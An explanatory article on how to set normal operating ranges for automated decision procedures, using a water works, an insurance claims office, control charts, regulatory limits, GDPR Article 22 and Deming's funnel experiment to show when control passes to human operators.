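# Defining normal operating ranges for automated decisions and handing off to human operators

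## What a normal operating range is and how a hand-off works

A normal operating range is the set of conditions in which an automated decision procedure may act alone. The procedure can be a simple rule, a machine's controller or a statistical model, as long as it chooses and carries out actions without a person's input each time. In a hand-off, also called an escalation, the procedure passes the decision, or control of the equipment, to a person when conditions leave the range.

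Letting a machine run within its normal range and handing off to a person outside it is older than the computer. Power looms had a version of this arrangement in the 1890s. The Long Pond water treatment plant in Falmouth, Massachusetts, which has five operators, runs this way for most of each day, with nobody in the building and one person on call, as the trade magazine TPO reported in *Advanced Instruments. An Expert Staff. It's an Unbreakable Combination* (2023).

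Routine decisions are worth automating because constant watching is dull and expensive. A person is kept in reserve because a fixed procedure covers only what its designers understood before operation began, as Kaliardos (1999) argued in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*. Designers who leave some decisions to human judgement gain flexibility but give up control over the outcomes. Kaliardos also reviewed attempts to divide work between people and machines by formula, which had rarely succeeded in practice, partly because designers could seldom say what "best" meant for a system as a whole. Designers can still calculate where to place a boundary once somebody has decided what it is for.

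### Two invented examples

The first of two invented examples is a waterworks that doses chlorine automatically. A sensor reads the chlorine concentration every hour. The readings average 1.00 milligram per litre (mg/L), with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter around the average) of 0.05 mg/L. Any concentration from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L is acceptable.

The second is an insurer's claims office that receives 2,000 claims a day. A program pays about 1,600 of them and sends about 400 to staff.

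At the water works, a hand-off means that something unusual has happened and someone gets a phone call. The claims office hands off claims steadily, a fifth of the day's total, and many of those 400 may turn out to have nothing wrong with them.

### The parts in order

An automated decision starts with a measurement, such as the hourly chlorine reading or the amount and policy details on a claim form. Someone has set a boundary on that measurement. If the measurement falls inside the boundary, the procedure acts. The controller adjusts the dosing valve slightly, or the claims program issues the payment. A measurement outside the boundary produces a signal, whether or not anything is wrong.

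The system then operates in a fallback state until a person arrives. The water works might stop its pumps and supply the town from a storage tank, while the claims office can hold the payment. The person looks at the situation and decides what to do. Finally, somebody has to return the procedure to automatic operation or let it return by itself.

The Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board, a group of state and provincial health and environmental managers, included nearly all of these parts in its rules for unattended plants, published in the 2012 edition of its water works standards. (A 2022 edition is now current, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*.) The plant must monitor every critical function automatically and distinguish minor alarms from major ones. The control system must be able to respond to a minor alarm and adjust by itself, but the plant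 must shut down on a major alarm. A certified operator must be on standby at all times, able to run the plant remotely and close enough to reach it in reasonable time. The board also asks for enough treated water in storage to meet demand during a stoppage, without which shutting down would be a poor fallback.

The minor alarm shows that not every boundary needs a person to respond when it is crossed. Plants often nest one boundary inside another. The Oregon Health Authority's *SCADA Alarms for Treatment Plants* (2021) gives an example for SCADA, the computer system that monitors and controls a plant. The first alarm on the cloudiness of filtered water is set at 0.25 units, the plant's own performance goal, and the second is set at 0.3, the regulatory limit.

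The Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board's standards prohibit a plant from restarting itself after a major alarm. The Illinois General Assembly's *Automatic Equipment* likewise allows automatic shutdown only if people restart the plant, except at plants that treat only groundwater, in processes closed to contamination. A mistaken restart can presumably do less harm at those plants.

Operators also have duties when no alarm has sounded. The board wants one of them on site at least once a day and staff to check the communication and control system every week, which is sensible because a plant with a dead alarm line looks the same as one with no problems. Before a plant can operate unattended, it has to run for at least six months with a certified operator on duty to show that the automation is reliable. The Wisconsin Administrative Code has a similar six-month trial for plants that use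 surface water, and the supplier must submit a list of the alarms from that period with its request to operate unattended.

### Where the idea came from

The principle of showing people only the exceptions comes from office management. In *Shop Management*, a text dating from 1903, the American engineer Taylor (1911) described the manager of a large business overwhelmed by letters and reports, each of which he feels he must initial. Taylor proposed an "exception principle", under which the manager receives only condensed, comparative summaries. An assistant has already marked every exception in them "to the past averages or to the standards", both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see how things are going in a few minutes and spend the rest of the day on policy and on judging the people under him.

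Taylor's phrase includes two measures, the past average and the standard. A result may be far from the past average and still meet the standard, or be typical and fail to meet it. Taylor gave no rule in that passage for how far from the average a result must be to count as an exception, so the assistant had to judge.

In weaving, a machine had already taken over the assistant's job. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* describes a power loom, completed in 1897, with a device that stopped it when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke or ran out. Without such a device, a loom would keep feeding lengthwise threads into the fabric with nothing to cross them, and produce damaged cloth until somebody noticed. According to the manual for the 1905 model, that loom also stopped when a lengthwise thread broke, so nobody had to watch it constantly and one operator could run several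 looms.

Toyota traces its principle of *jidoka*, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch", to these looms. In its factories today, a machine stops when it detects an abnormality and a display board lights up. Workers need to respond only when this happens. The company holds that people must do a job well by hand and learn to recognise when it is going wrong before they build that recognition into a machine.

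The loom's boundary was easy to define because a thread is either there or it isn't. But chlorine readings of 1.02, 1.07, 1.13 and 1.18 mg/L rise without a clear break, so somebody has to decide where the normal range ends.

### Routine scatter and findable causes

Walter Shewhart worked on this problem at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. In *Quality Control Charts*, Shewhart (1926) wrote that no manufacturer can make all units of a product identical, so the realistic aim is a product that varies no more than chance can account for. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) gave the example of handwriting. A person who writes the letter *a* repeatedly cannot make the letters all alike, however hard they try, but the letters vary within a range that is recognisably the writer's own. He called a phenomenon "controlled" when past experience allows people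 to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future.

There are two kinds of variation. Common-cause variation is the routine scatter of a stable process, the sum of many influences that aren't worth tracing individually. Special-cause variation comes from a specific, identifiable change in the process. Shewhart called these causes "chance" and "assignable"; the statistician W. Edwards Deming later renamed the chance causes "common", according to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of an online book. At the water works, a reading of 1.04 mg/L after one of 0.98 is ordinary scatter. The water is still acceptable at 1.30 mg/L, but that reading lies six standard deviations above the average and very likely has a specific cause, such as a stuck valve or a failing sensor.

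Shewhart drew a control chart to tell the two apart. It plots results in time order against two limits calculated from the process's own past, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. One of his examples shows why judging the figures by eye is unreliable. Bell's records gave monthly counts of defective items for two kinds of telephone apparatus. In May, 15 of 498 items of type A were defective, or 3.01%. In February, 3 of 99 items of type B were defective, or 3.03%. Both types averaged about 1% over the year, so the two months look equally bad. On the charts, only the type A month fell outside the limits, because chance alone can easily produce a rate as high as type B's in a sample of 99. Type A also fell outside the limits in October, and investigators later found at least some of the causes.

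Shewhart was blunt that no theorem could settle whether such limits mark a real difference, which is an empirical question. His early evidence came from about thirty telephone items the company made in very large lots. In 1923–24, 68% of the results were in control and 1.4% of the product was defective. By 1926, after engineers had used points outside the limits to find and remove causes, the figures were 84% and 0.8%. This before-and-after comparison had no comparison group, so other improvements at the company may have contributed. Shewhart himself called the evidence one-sided. It suggested that points outside the limits had findable causes, but it could not show that points inside had none.

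He tested this on a new insulating material. Engineers took 204 measurements of its electrical resistance and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside the limits, so the engineers looked for causes, found several and removed them. A new series of measurements then stayed within the limits. Because the material mattered to the company, the engineers put considerably more work into looking for other causes, but found none. This is only one case, but it is the right sort of test because people seldom search hard for causes when a chart shows nothing outside the limits.

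*Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2023) describes a point outside the control limits as a sign of a potential change in the process that may need attention. Whoever investigates it may decide to act or to carry on monitoring.

### The whole stream and the single case

A control chart is a process-level check, which tests whether the stream of measurements or decisions as a whole still behaves as it did. The claims office could use one on its average daily payment, or on the share of claims that go to staff. But the office also has to settle each claim, so it needs a case-level check, which tests whether the program may decide that claim.

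Neither check can replace the other. A single $50,000 claim on an otherwise ordinary day of 2,000 claims raises the day's average by about $25. A chart of daily averages could easily miss that, but a limit on claim size would stop the claim immediately. If one repair garage starts sending in sixty modest, complete and plausible claims a week, each claim will pass the case-level check, and only someone who looks at the stream garage by garage will see the change.

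The person's decision also differs. In a case-level hand-off, a clerk handles one claim while the program continues with the rest. A process-level signal raises doubt about all of the program's output, so someone may have to decide whether it should keep paying claims at all. The distinction matters less at the water works, because every reading comes from the same stream and a hand-off concerns the whole plant.

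### Two opposite errors

Any boundary allows two kinds of error. The procedure can act when a person was needed, as when the program pays a fraudulent claim or the controller keeps dosing based on readings from a failed sensor. It can also call a person unnecessarily, as when an operator drives to the plant at night and finds it working normally. On a control chart, a signal when nothing has changed is called a false alarm.

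A wider range means fewer needless calls but more missed trouble. If the claims office loosened its rule so that 300 claims a day went to staff instead of 400, staff would review 100 fewer claims a day, but those claims would go out without anyone looking at them. Shewhart described the problem as balancing the financial cost of looking for nonexistent trouble against that of overlooking real trouble. He thought that each measured quality probably had its own best limits, but for practical purposes he wanted one value that would work for nearly all of them. He chose three standard deviations because experience suggested that it was acceptable. This value is a convention with a good record, but it is not guaranteed to suit a plant where a missed fault could make people ill.

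Better use of the data can reduce both errors at once. Shewhart showed that for large samples from a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the average of 63 measurements detects a shift about as often as the median of 100. But once the measurements and the method are fixed, reducing one error increases the other. This applies to choosing how wide to make the limits, how many odd readings to wait for before calling someone, and how unusual a claim must be before a clerk sees it.

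## Choosing which boundary counts as normal

An operator who calls the chlorine level normal may mean that the level is typical, that the water is safe to drink, that the controller has handled similar water before, or that the controller is allowed to respond without human approval. Each meaning gives a different boundary, so someone has to choose one before setting the width of the limits.

### Four boundaries

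Control limits mark the range in which a process usually stays. At the water works, they are 0.85 and 1.15 mg/L, three standard deviations either side of the average. Acceptable limits, here 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L, mark what is safe or required, regardless of how the process usually behaves.

The tested range is the set of conditions in which somebody has shown that the procedure works. Suppose the water works held its six-month trial from October to March, when the river was between 2 and 14 °C. The tested range then stops at 14 °C, even if the controller would work well at 20 °C.

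The authorised range is the set of decisions the procedure is allowed to make without a person. A law, a contract or a manager's instruction sets this range, so it can be narrower or wider than what the procedure is able to do. For example, a controller may be allowed to adjust a dosing valve but not to restart the plant after a major alarm.

At the claims office, a usual claim resembles claims from the past year, and an acceptable payment is the right amount to the right person under a valid policy. The tested range covers the kinds of claim for which the office has compared the program's decisions with those of experienced clerks. The program has authority to pay claims but not to refuse them.

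The four boundaries are not all on one scale. Control limits and acceptable limits both apply to the chlorine reading, but the tested range also depends on surrounding conditions, such as temperature, and limits on authority apply to actions.

### How the boundaries come apart

A process can be stable and still produce bad results. If a badly adjusted controller held the chlorine at an average of 0.40 mg/L with a standard deviation of 0.02, the control limits would be 0.34 and 0.46. The chart might flag nothing for months even though every reading was too low. Shewhart would have called this process controlled. Similarly, if the claims program left the sales tax out of every repair payment, the daily average would look steady because the baseline included the same mistake.

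Rare conditions are often harmless, as with the chlorine reading of 1.30 mg/L. A hailstorm might triple the number of claims for dented cars, all genuine and easy to assess. A chart of daily claims would correctly signal a change, but the payments would still be right.

A condition can also be safe and look usual but be new to the automation. In July the river reaches 22 °C and the chlorine reading is still 1.00 mg/L, but the controller has to dose more to keep it there because chlorine breaks down faster in warm water. Nobody has yet observed the controller doing this. At the claims office, the first claims under a new electric bicycle policy may be small, honest and easy for any clerk to handle, but nobody has checked the program's answers on such claims.

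### How regulated industries stack their limits

US nuclear reactors operate under technical specifications that form part of their licence. *Technical specifications*, the federal rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires several kinds of limit, each with a different duty. A safety limit restricts an important process variable to protect the physical barriers that contain radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operating company must shut it down, report the event, review the cause and wait for the regulator's permission to restart.

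A limiting safety system setting is the point at which an automatic protective device acts. Where the variable also has a safety limit, the setting must be far enough from that limit for the device to correct the problem before the variable reaches it. The size of the gap depends on how fast the problem develops and how fast the response works. If chlorine at the water works fell by 0.1 mg/L an hour, it would take 3.5 hours to drop from the lower control limit to the lower acceptable limit. With hourly readings, the drop could go unnoticed for an hour, leaving 2.5 hours to respond, so an operator who lived three hours away would arrive too late.

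Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment that must be working. If the plant falls short, the company must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit. A reactor can therefore leave its permitted range because a backup pump has broken, even if every temperature and pressure is within limits. Likewise, the water works has left its range when the chlorine is at 1.00 mg/L but the alarm line is not working.

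The numerical limits come mainly from engineering analysis. In an example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 pounds per square inch, so the specification sets the limit at 1325, whatever the reactor's usual pressure. Operating history has a narrower role, as one of the grounds on which equipment can require a limiting condition. A separate rule for commercial plants, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* in the eCFR, also defines operating limits by consequence, as those beyond which the plant could fail to perform a required safety function.

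An automated controller can work inside such limits, but it still needs its own tested range. Cetiner, Muhlheim and colleagues designed a controller for small reactors that would choose corrective actions when a component failed or deteriorated (*Development of an Automated Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System*, 2014). They demonstrated part of the method on a simple hydraulic loop, which is a very small tested range for a tool meant to run a plant with several reactors.

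US rules for plants that handle dangerous chemicals draw a different distinction, between safe limits and operating limits. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to record safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and to evaluate what happens outside them. Their operating procedures must separately state operating limits and how to correct or avoid deviations.

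Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, by two safety consultants, gives the example of a process that normally runs at 100–120 °C. Outside those operating limits, staff or the control system act to bring the temperature back before it reaches a safe limit. Often there is no further buffer between the safe limit and the worst outcome. The operating limits are a target that engineers chose for safety, quality and ease of running, not control limits. If the reactor usually stayed between 108 and 112 °C, a reading of 118 would be within its operating limits but still worth checking.

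The consultants report that some plants document only one set of limits, often without making clear which set it is. Others present their alarm settings as their limits, but engineers chose many of those settings for product quality. In those cases, the plant has a quality limit where a safety limit should be. The article gives no counts, so it is hard to say how common these mistakes are.

For automated vehicles, the boundary is the operational design domain. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), standard J3016 from the engineering body SAE International defines this as the conditions in which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a set area, in daylight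 and at no more than 25 mph.

Designing a vehicle for certain conditions does not show that it works in them. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should also provide evidence that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may need to restrict the conditions further.

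A well-tested list of conditions can still miss what makes a particular moment difficult. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas, on a clear, dry morning in January 2026. The car prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The weather and light gave no reason to call anyone, and only a case-level check could find the difficulty in the scene itself.

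### Permission to decide

For decisions about people, the law may set the authorised range. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the article applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which holds whether or not the person invokes it.

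There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It said that its customers made the decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, the score would have counted only as preparation for a decision, and Article 22 would not have applied to the agency.

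The court held that producing the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would escape the article's requirements, while the lender generally could not explain a score it had not calculated. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that this holding depended on the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Putting a person at the end of the process therefore may not take it outside Article 22, depending on how far that person's decision follows the machine's output.

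This could affect the claims office if it were in the EU. Its program leaves refusals to staff, but if clerks refused nearly every claim the program marked as doubtful, a court might treat the mark as the decision. That would extend the ruling, which concerned two separate companies and the gap in protection between them. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on health data, so the authorised range could include a claim for a broken windscreen but exclude an equally simple one for a broken wrist.

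The authorised range can change while the process stays the same. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. EDRi, a digital rights network, wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member governments' first compromise draft appeared to drop the changes to that article. A draft from two European Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that final talks could not start until the Parliament had settled its own.

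### When normal means common

Medical laboratories often print a blood test result beside a reference interval, the range that covers the central 95% of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. If a healthy person takes 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside its interval is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

Real blood tests are not fully independent, which usually lowers the chance that a healthy person gets at least one abnormal result. If all 20 tests measured exactly the same thing, that chance would be 5%. But healthy people would still average one abnormal result each, however the tests were related.

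The same arithmetic applies to the claims office. Suppose each check passes 95% of sound claims and the checks are independent. If all 2,000 claims in a day were sound, four checks would send 371 of them to staff and five would send 452. The office could therefore hand off 400 claims a day even if none were bad.

Wider intervals would flag fewer healthy people. To keep the share of healthy people who fail at least one of 20 tests down to 5%, each interval would have to cover about 99.74% of them, almost exactly the share of a normal distribution that lies within three standard deviations. But more sick people would also fall inside the wider intervals. How many depends on how illness changes the result, which a laboratory cannot learn by measuring only healthy people. Somebody also has to judge which people are healthy enough to include in the sample before the laboratory can find their central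 95%.

### Why past data cannot fix the boundary alone

The argument applies well beyond medicine, and it runs as follows:

1. A normal operating range should contain the conditions in which the procedure can properly act alone.
2. Past data show how often conditions occurred, but rare conditions need not be harmful and common ones need not be safe.
3. Past data leave out conditions that have not happened yet.
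4. What counts as normal depends on season, load and purpose, and the data cannot settle which past periods are the right comparison.
5. So somebody has to supply knowledge, or make a decision, that is not in the data.

One objection to the second premise is that records can include outcomes as well as conditions. An insurer that knows which past claims were fraudulent can estimate how often each kind of claim causes a loss. Such estimates help a good deal with frequent, moderate harms, but less with severe harms that have happened once or never. The records may also be misleadingly incomplete, since nobody looks for fraud in claims that the program has already paid. Someone also has to decide how much loss is tolerable.

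The third premise is easy to underestimate. If floods come once in ten years on average and are equally likely at any time, there is about a 95% chance that none will occur during a six-month trial. The water works could then pass its trial without a fault, but the trial would not show how the controller handles floods. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs might flag the flood water as new, but that would not show whether the controller would dose it safely.

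What counts as normal depends on the season, the time of day and the purpose of the operation. A dosing rate that is routine in August would be strange in January, and a flow that is normal at breakfast time would be suspicious at three in the morning. Staff who disinfect a repaired pipe want far more chlorine in it than anyone should drink. The US chemical safety rule addresses such differences by requiring separate instructions for each operating phase, including first startup, temporary operation and startup after an emergency shutdown. More data can show that these phases differ, but choosing the right range still requires knowing which phase the plant is in. Recent data can also mislead if people have gradually come to accept abnormal conditions.

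The best reply is that competent engineers never relied on past data alone. They can estimate roughly what pressure will burst a vessel without seeing one burst. The chemical rule requires a hazard analysis by a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including someone with experience of that particular process. The team can consider failures that the plant has never had. Layers of limits give people a chance to correct a mistake in any one of them. Together, these practices fill much of the gap left by past data, and may fill nearly all of it for a well-understood variable such as pressure.

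It covers less where nobody has a good theory of what causes harm. The claims office has no equivalent of bursting pressure, so its engineers have little to calculate from. Hazard analysis also depends on what the team thinks to ask. Layers add protection only if they can fail independently. When the controller and both alarms read the same faulty chlorine sensor, three limits give no more protection than one.

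### Writing down all four

Staff can write down each boundary separately and let the automation act alone only where all four overlap. Whoever understands the harm should set the acceptable limits first, because looking at the usual readings beforehand makes it tempting to call them acceptable. For the tested range, staff list the conditions of the trial, including ones nobody thought of as conditions at the time, such as the season. They write the authorised range as a list of actions and calculate control limits from baseline data.

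At the water works, a reading of 1.04 mg/L in January, with the river at 8 °C, is within every boundary, so the controller may adjust the valve. The same reading in July needs a person's decision, at least until an operator has supervised the controller through a summer. For the badly adjusted controller that averaged 0.40 mg/L, the control limits and acceptable limits do not overlap. That plant has no normal operating range, and its staff should repair the process before they set any alarms.

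The overlap is likely to be smaller than any of the four boundaries alone, so this approach produces more hand-offs. Dropping the control limits and keeping only the acceptable limits would reduce calls, but the controller would then carry on alone at 1.30 mg/L, and the plant would lose its early warning of a stuck valve.

A better way to limit the cost is to give each edge its own response, so that crossing a mild one does not stop the plant. Shutdown is not always the cautious choice anyway. The US nuclear rule exempts fuel reprocessing plants from shutting down after they exceed a safety limit if doing so would reduce the margin of safety further. For the two invented examples, the responses might look like this:

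| Edge | Water works | Claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Control limits | Below 0.85 or above 1.15 mg/L: hold the dose steady and phone the operator to look for a cause | A jump in claims from one garage: hold its payments while staff investigate |
| Acceptable limits | Below 0.5 or above 2.0 mg/L: stop the pumps and supply the town from the tank | A payment that does not match the policy: block it until a clerk corrects it |
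| Tested range | River above 14 °C: an operator supervises the dosing and records the results as a new trial | A new kind of policy: a clerk decides, and the office keeps the program's answer for comparison |
| Authorised range | Restart after a major alarm: wait for the operator | Refusal of a claim: a clerk decides, with the time and power to disagree with the program |

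## Calculating control limits from baseline data

Control limits are the only one of the four boundaries calculated entirely from the process's past data. The water works has to derive its limits of 0.85 and 1.15 from a few weeks of old chlorine readings, and a mistake in doing so can produce a chart that looks normal.

Zwetsloot and colleagues divide the work into four phases. In Phase 0, staff decide what to measure and how. In Phase I, they study a stretch of past data, the baseline, and calculate limits from it. In Phase II, they use the chart routinely on new readings. In Phase III, they maintain the chart, because processes change and old limits stop fitting them. Most research concerns the middle two phases, especially Phase II. Zwetsloot and colleagues want far more attention given to the early phases, since people learn the most about a process in Phase I. They quote Harold Dodge,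 a colleague of Shewhart, who called statistical quality control "90% engineering and 10% statistics".

### Choosing the measurement and checking the instrument

A useful measurement changes when the problem of interest occurs and otherwise stays stable. For the claims office, the share of automatic payments that are wrong is a better measurement to chart than total daily payments, which rise after every hailstorm. A clerk can estimate this share each day by rechecking 100 of the day's roughly 1,600 automatic payments, picked at random. The share is normally 2%.

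Stored records usually need sorting before they can be used to calculate control limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention a machine vibration project in which researchers had to separate normal running from maintenance and energy-saving modes. The water works would likewise leave out the hours when a technician was cleaning the sensor.

The sensor's random error adds to the scatter in the readings. When sources of scatter are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. If the standard deviation is 0.04 mg/L for the chlorine in the water and 0.03 mg/L for the sensor's error, the readings have a standard deviation of √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05 mg/L. Changes in the sensor therefore affect the chart as well as changes in the water. If the standard deviation of the sensor's error doubled to 0.06 mg/L, nearly 4% of readings would fall outside the limits even though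 the water had not changed.

A constant error, such as a sensor always reading 0.10 too high, does not show on the control chart. Staff can measure constant error by testing a sample of known concentration, and random error by testing the same sample several times. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) points out that staff can correct a stable, known bias but cannot subtract random error from a single reading, because they don't know what the error was in that reading.

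At the claims office, clerks measure the error rate by auditing. If they miss half the errors, a recorded rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%. Mohammed, Worthington and Woodall (2008), in *Plotting basic control charts*, retell a case of Deming's in which a factory's inspection figures stayed much closer to the centre line than chance would produce. The inspector had been too frightened to record the real failure rates and was making up figures just below the permitted limit.

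### Grouping the readings

Each point on the chart can be a single reading or the average of several. Averages of four independent readings vary half as much as single readings, so a four-hour average of the chlorine level has a standard deviation of 0.025 and control limits of 0.925 and 1.075.

Which readings are grouped together matters as much as how many. Because the scatter within groups sets the control limits, the groups should be chosen so that a real cause makes them differ from each other instead of widening the scatter within each one. If the water works had two dosing pumps and every group contained readings from both, a fault in one pump would spread out the readings within every group but might barely move the averages. A separate chart for each pump would show the fault. Choosing the groups therefore requires knowledge of the plant that no formula can supply.

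### Collecting and cleaning the baseline

Say the water works collects 500 hourly readings, about three weeks' worth. Staff plot them on a control chart with trial limits.

For single readings, staff usually estimate the standard deviation by averaging the size of the change from one reading to the next, ignoring its direction, and dividing by 1.128. This is the ratio of the average change to the standard deviation when readings are independent and normally distributed. For example, an average change of 0.0564 mg/L gives a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L. Mohammed and colleagues apply this method to a patient's blood pressure on 26 consecutive mornings. The average was 173.2 and the average change about 11, so the limits were roughly 144 and 202, and the chart flagged the reading on day 6 as unusually low.

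Using neighbours gives some protection against a contaminated baseline, one that includes a spell of trouble. Suppose a sticking valve held the chlorine at an average of 1.30 for 50 consecutive hours out of the 500. The ordinary formula, which uses each reading's distance from the overall average, then gives a standard deviation of 0.10, double the true figure, and limits of 0.72 and 1.34. If the valve stuck again, about four readings in five would pass as normal. But the spell begins once and ends once, so it distorts only two of the 499 changes between neighbours. Limits from those changes are 0.88 and 1.18, and nearly all 50 bad readings stand out. (If the trouble came and went from hour to hour, it would inflate the changes too. The median change resists this better, with a different multiplier.)

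Staff then look for a cause. If the log shows that the valve stuck, they delete those 50 readings, recalculate the limits and check again. If they find no cause, they keep the readings. A single reading outside the limits is weak evidence of a fault, because even a stable process has a 74% chance of putting at least one of 500 readings outside three-sigma (three-standard-deviation) limits.

Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that deleting points because they look odd biases the estimates, and the bias can be large. For example, removing every reading more than two standard deviations from the average, about 1 in 22, from a clean baseline would make the ordinary estimate of the standard deviation 12% too low. The chart would then give a false alarm about every five days instead of every fifteen.

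### Setting the limits

With a clean baseline, control limits set three standard deviations either side of the average are 1.00 ± 0.15 mg/L, or 0.85 and 1.15 mg/L. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them fall outside these limits when nothing has changed. If each reading independently has the same chance p of falling outside, the first signal comes on reading k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × p. The mean of k, called the average run length, is 1/p. Here, the average run length between false alarms is 1/0.0027, or 370 readings, which is about 15 days.

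False alarms come at irregular intervals. A chart with three-sigma limits and hourly readings has a 6% chance of a false alarm in the first 24 hours, and half the time the first one comes within 257 readings, or about 11 days. False alarms also increase with the number of charts. A plant with fifty hourly charts plots 1,200 points a day and can expect about three false alarms daily, so whether three-sigma limits are tolerable depends on the consequences of each false alarm.

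The same formula gives the time to catch a real change. If the chlorine rises to 1.10 and stays there, each reading has a 16% chance of exceeding 1.15, so the chart takes about six hours on average to signal. If the rise began at the start of a four-hour group, a chart of four-hour averages would catch it in just under five hours, and it would give a false alarm only every two months. But averaging makes brief problems much harder to detect. A one-hour spike to 1.20 has an 84% chance of crossing the limit on the hourly chart and only a 16% chance on the chart of averages.

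### A chart for proportions

The claims office counts errors, so it doesn't need to estimate scatter separately. If each of n payments independently has the same chance p of being wrong, the share of wrong payments has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 payments and an error rate of 2%, that is √(0.02 × 0.98/100) = 1.4%. The upper limit is 2% + 3 × 1.4% = 6.2%, so a day's errors trigger a signal only if there are seven or more.

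The normal distribution underestimates the false-alarm rate here, because a count that averages two a day cannot fall far below its average but can rise well above it. The chance of exceeding the upper limit would be 0.14% under the normal distribution, but the exact binomial calculation gives 0.4%, or about one false alarm in 246 days, which is probably acceptable to the office.

If the program's error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of seven or more errors in the sample is 10.6%, so the chart takes about nine days on average to detect the increase. In that time the program makes roughly 300 more wrong payments than usual. Auditing 400 payments a day would cut the delay to just over two days but would take four times the work.

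The lower limit comes out negative, so staff set it to zero, and no single day can signal for having too few errors. They should still look into a run of days with no errors. Four in a row happen by chance about 3 times in 10,000, and a more likely explanation is that the auditor has stopped checking.

Mohammed and colleagues give an example in which each quarter has its own limits because the number of patients varies. Over 24 quarters, a hospital admitted 1,406 patients with a broken hip, and 345 of them died, about 25%. For the first quarter, with 56 patients, the limits run from about 7% to 42%. Every quarter's death rate was within its limits, so there was no reason to investigate the worst quarter. To reduce deaths, the hospital would have to change how it treated these patients generally.

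Real errors often break the formula's assumptions. They may come in batches, such as when a garage changes its invoice layout and the program misreads all of its claims that day. Far too many points then fall outside the limits. Statisticians can widen the limits to allow for this, but according to the same tutorial, wider limits don't explain why the errors cluster, and somebody still has to investigate.

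### Why routine variation should be left alone

Deming used a marble and a funnel to show the effect of adjusting a process in response to a single result, such as turning the dose down a little after a reading of 1.06. Someone drops the marble through the funnel at a target, marks where it lands, and then either leaves the funnel alone or moves it to make up for the miss. According to *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007), Deming credited the demonstration to the statistician Lloyd Nelson.

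With the funnel fixed over the target, the marble misses by independent random errors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, each with variance σ². If the operator instead moves the funnel after each drop by the exact opposite of the last miss, the first marble lands at e₁, the funnel moves to −e₁, and the second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. Cancelling that miss moves the funnel to −e₂, so the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every result after the first is the difference between two independent errors. Their variances add, so the variance is 2σ², twice what it would have been if the operator had done nothing. The standard deviation rises by 41%, and a simulation in SPC for Excel's *Variation and the Funnel Experiment* found a 40% rise.

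At the water works, that would raise the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.071. About 3.4% of readings, or nearly one a day, would cross the old limits, all because of the corrections. Deming called this "tampering", according to the Deming Institute.

Two other rules give even worse results. If the operator places the funnel as far beyond the target as the last marble fell short of it, the results swing more and more widely from side to side. If the operator sets the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed, the results wander away from the target and may never return. Olsen compares this to matching each item's colour to the previous one without looking at the original. In Olsen's classes, a student fires a toy dart gun at a line on the blackboard. When the first dart lands to the right, some of the class always call out to aim left.

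The water works' controller also adjusts the dose after each reading. Whether this is the same mistake depends on how much the controller corrects and how long deviations last. Correcting a fifth of each miss raises the variance of purely random errors by only 11% and lets the controller follow a real drift. If deviations tend to persist, with a correlation of r between one reading and the next, full correction gives a variance of 2(1 − r)σ², which is an improvement whenever r is above 0.5. The baseline figure of 0.05 already includes the effect of the controller's adjustments, so the funnel is mainly a warning to an operator who adds corrections by hand.

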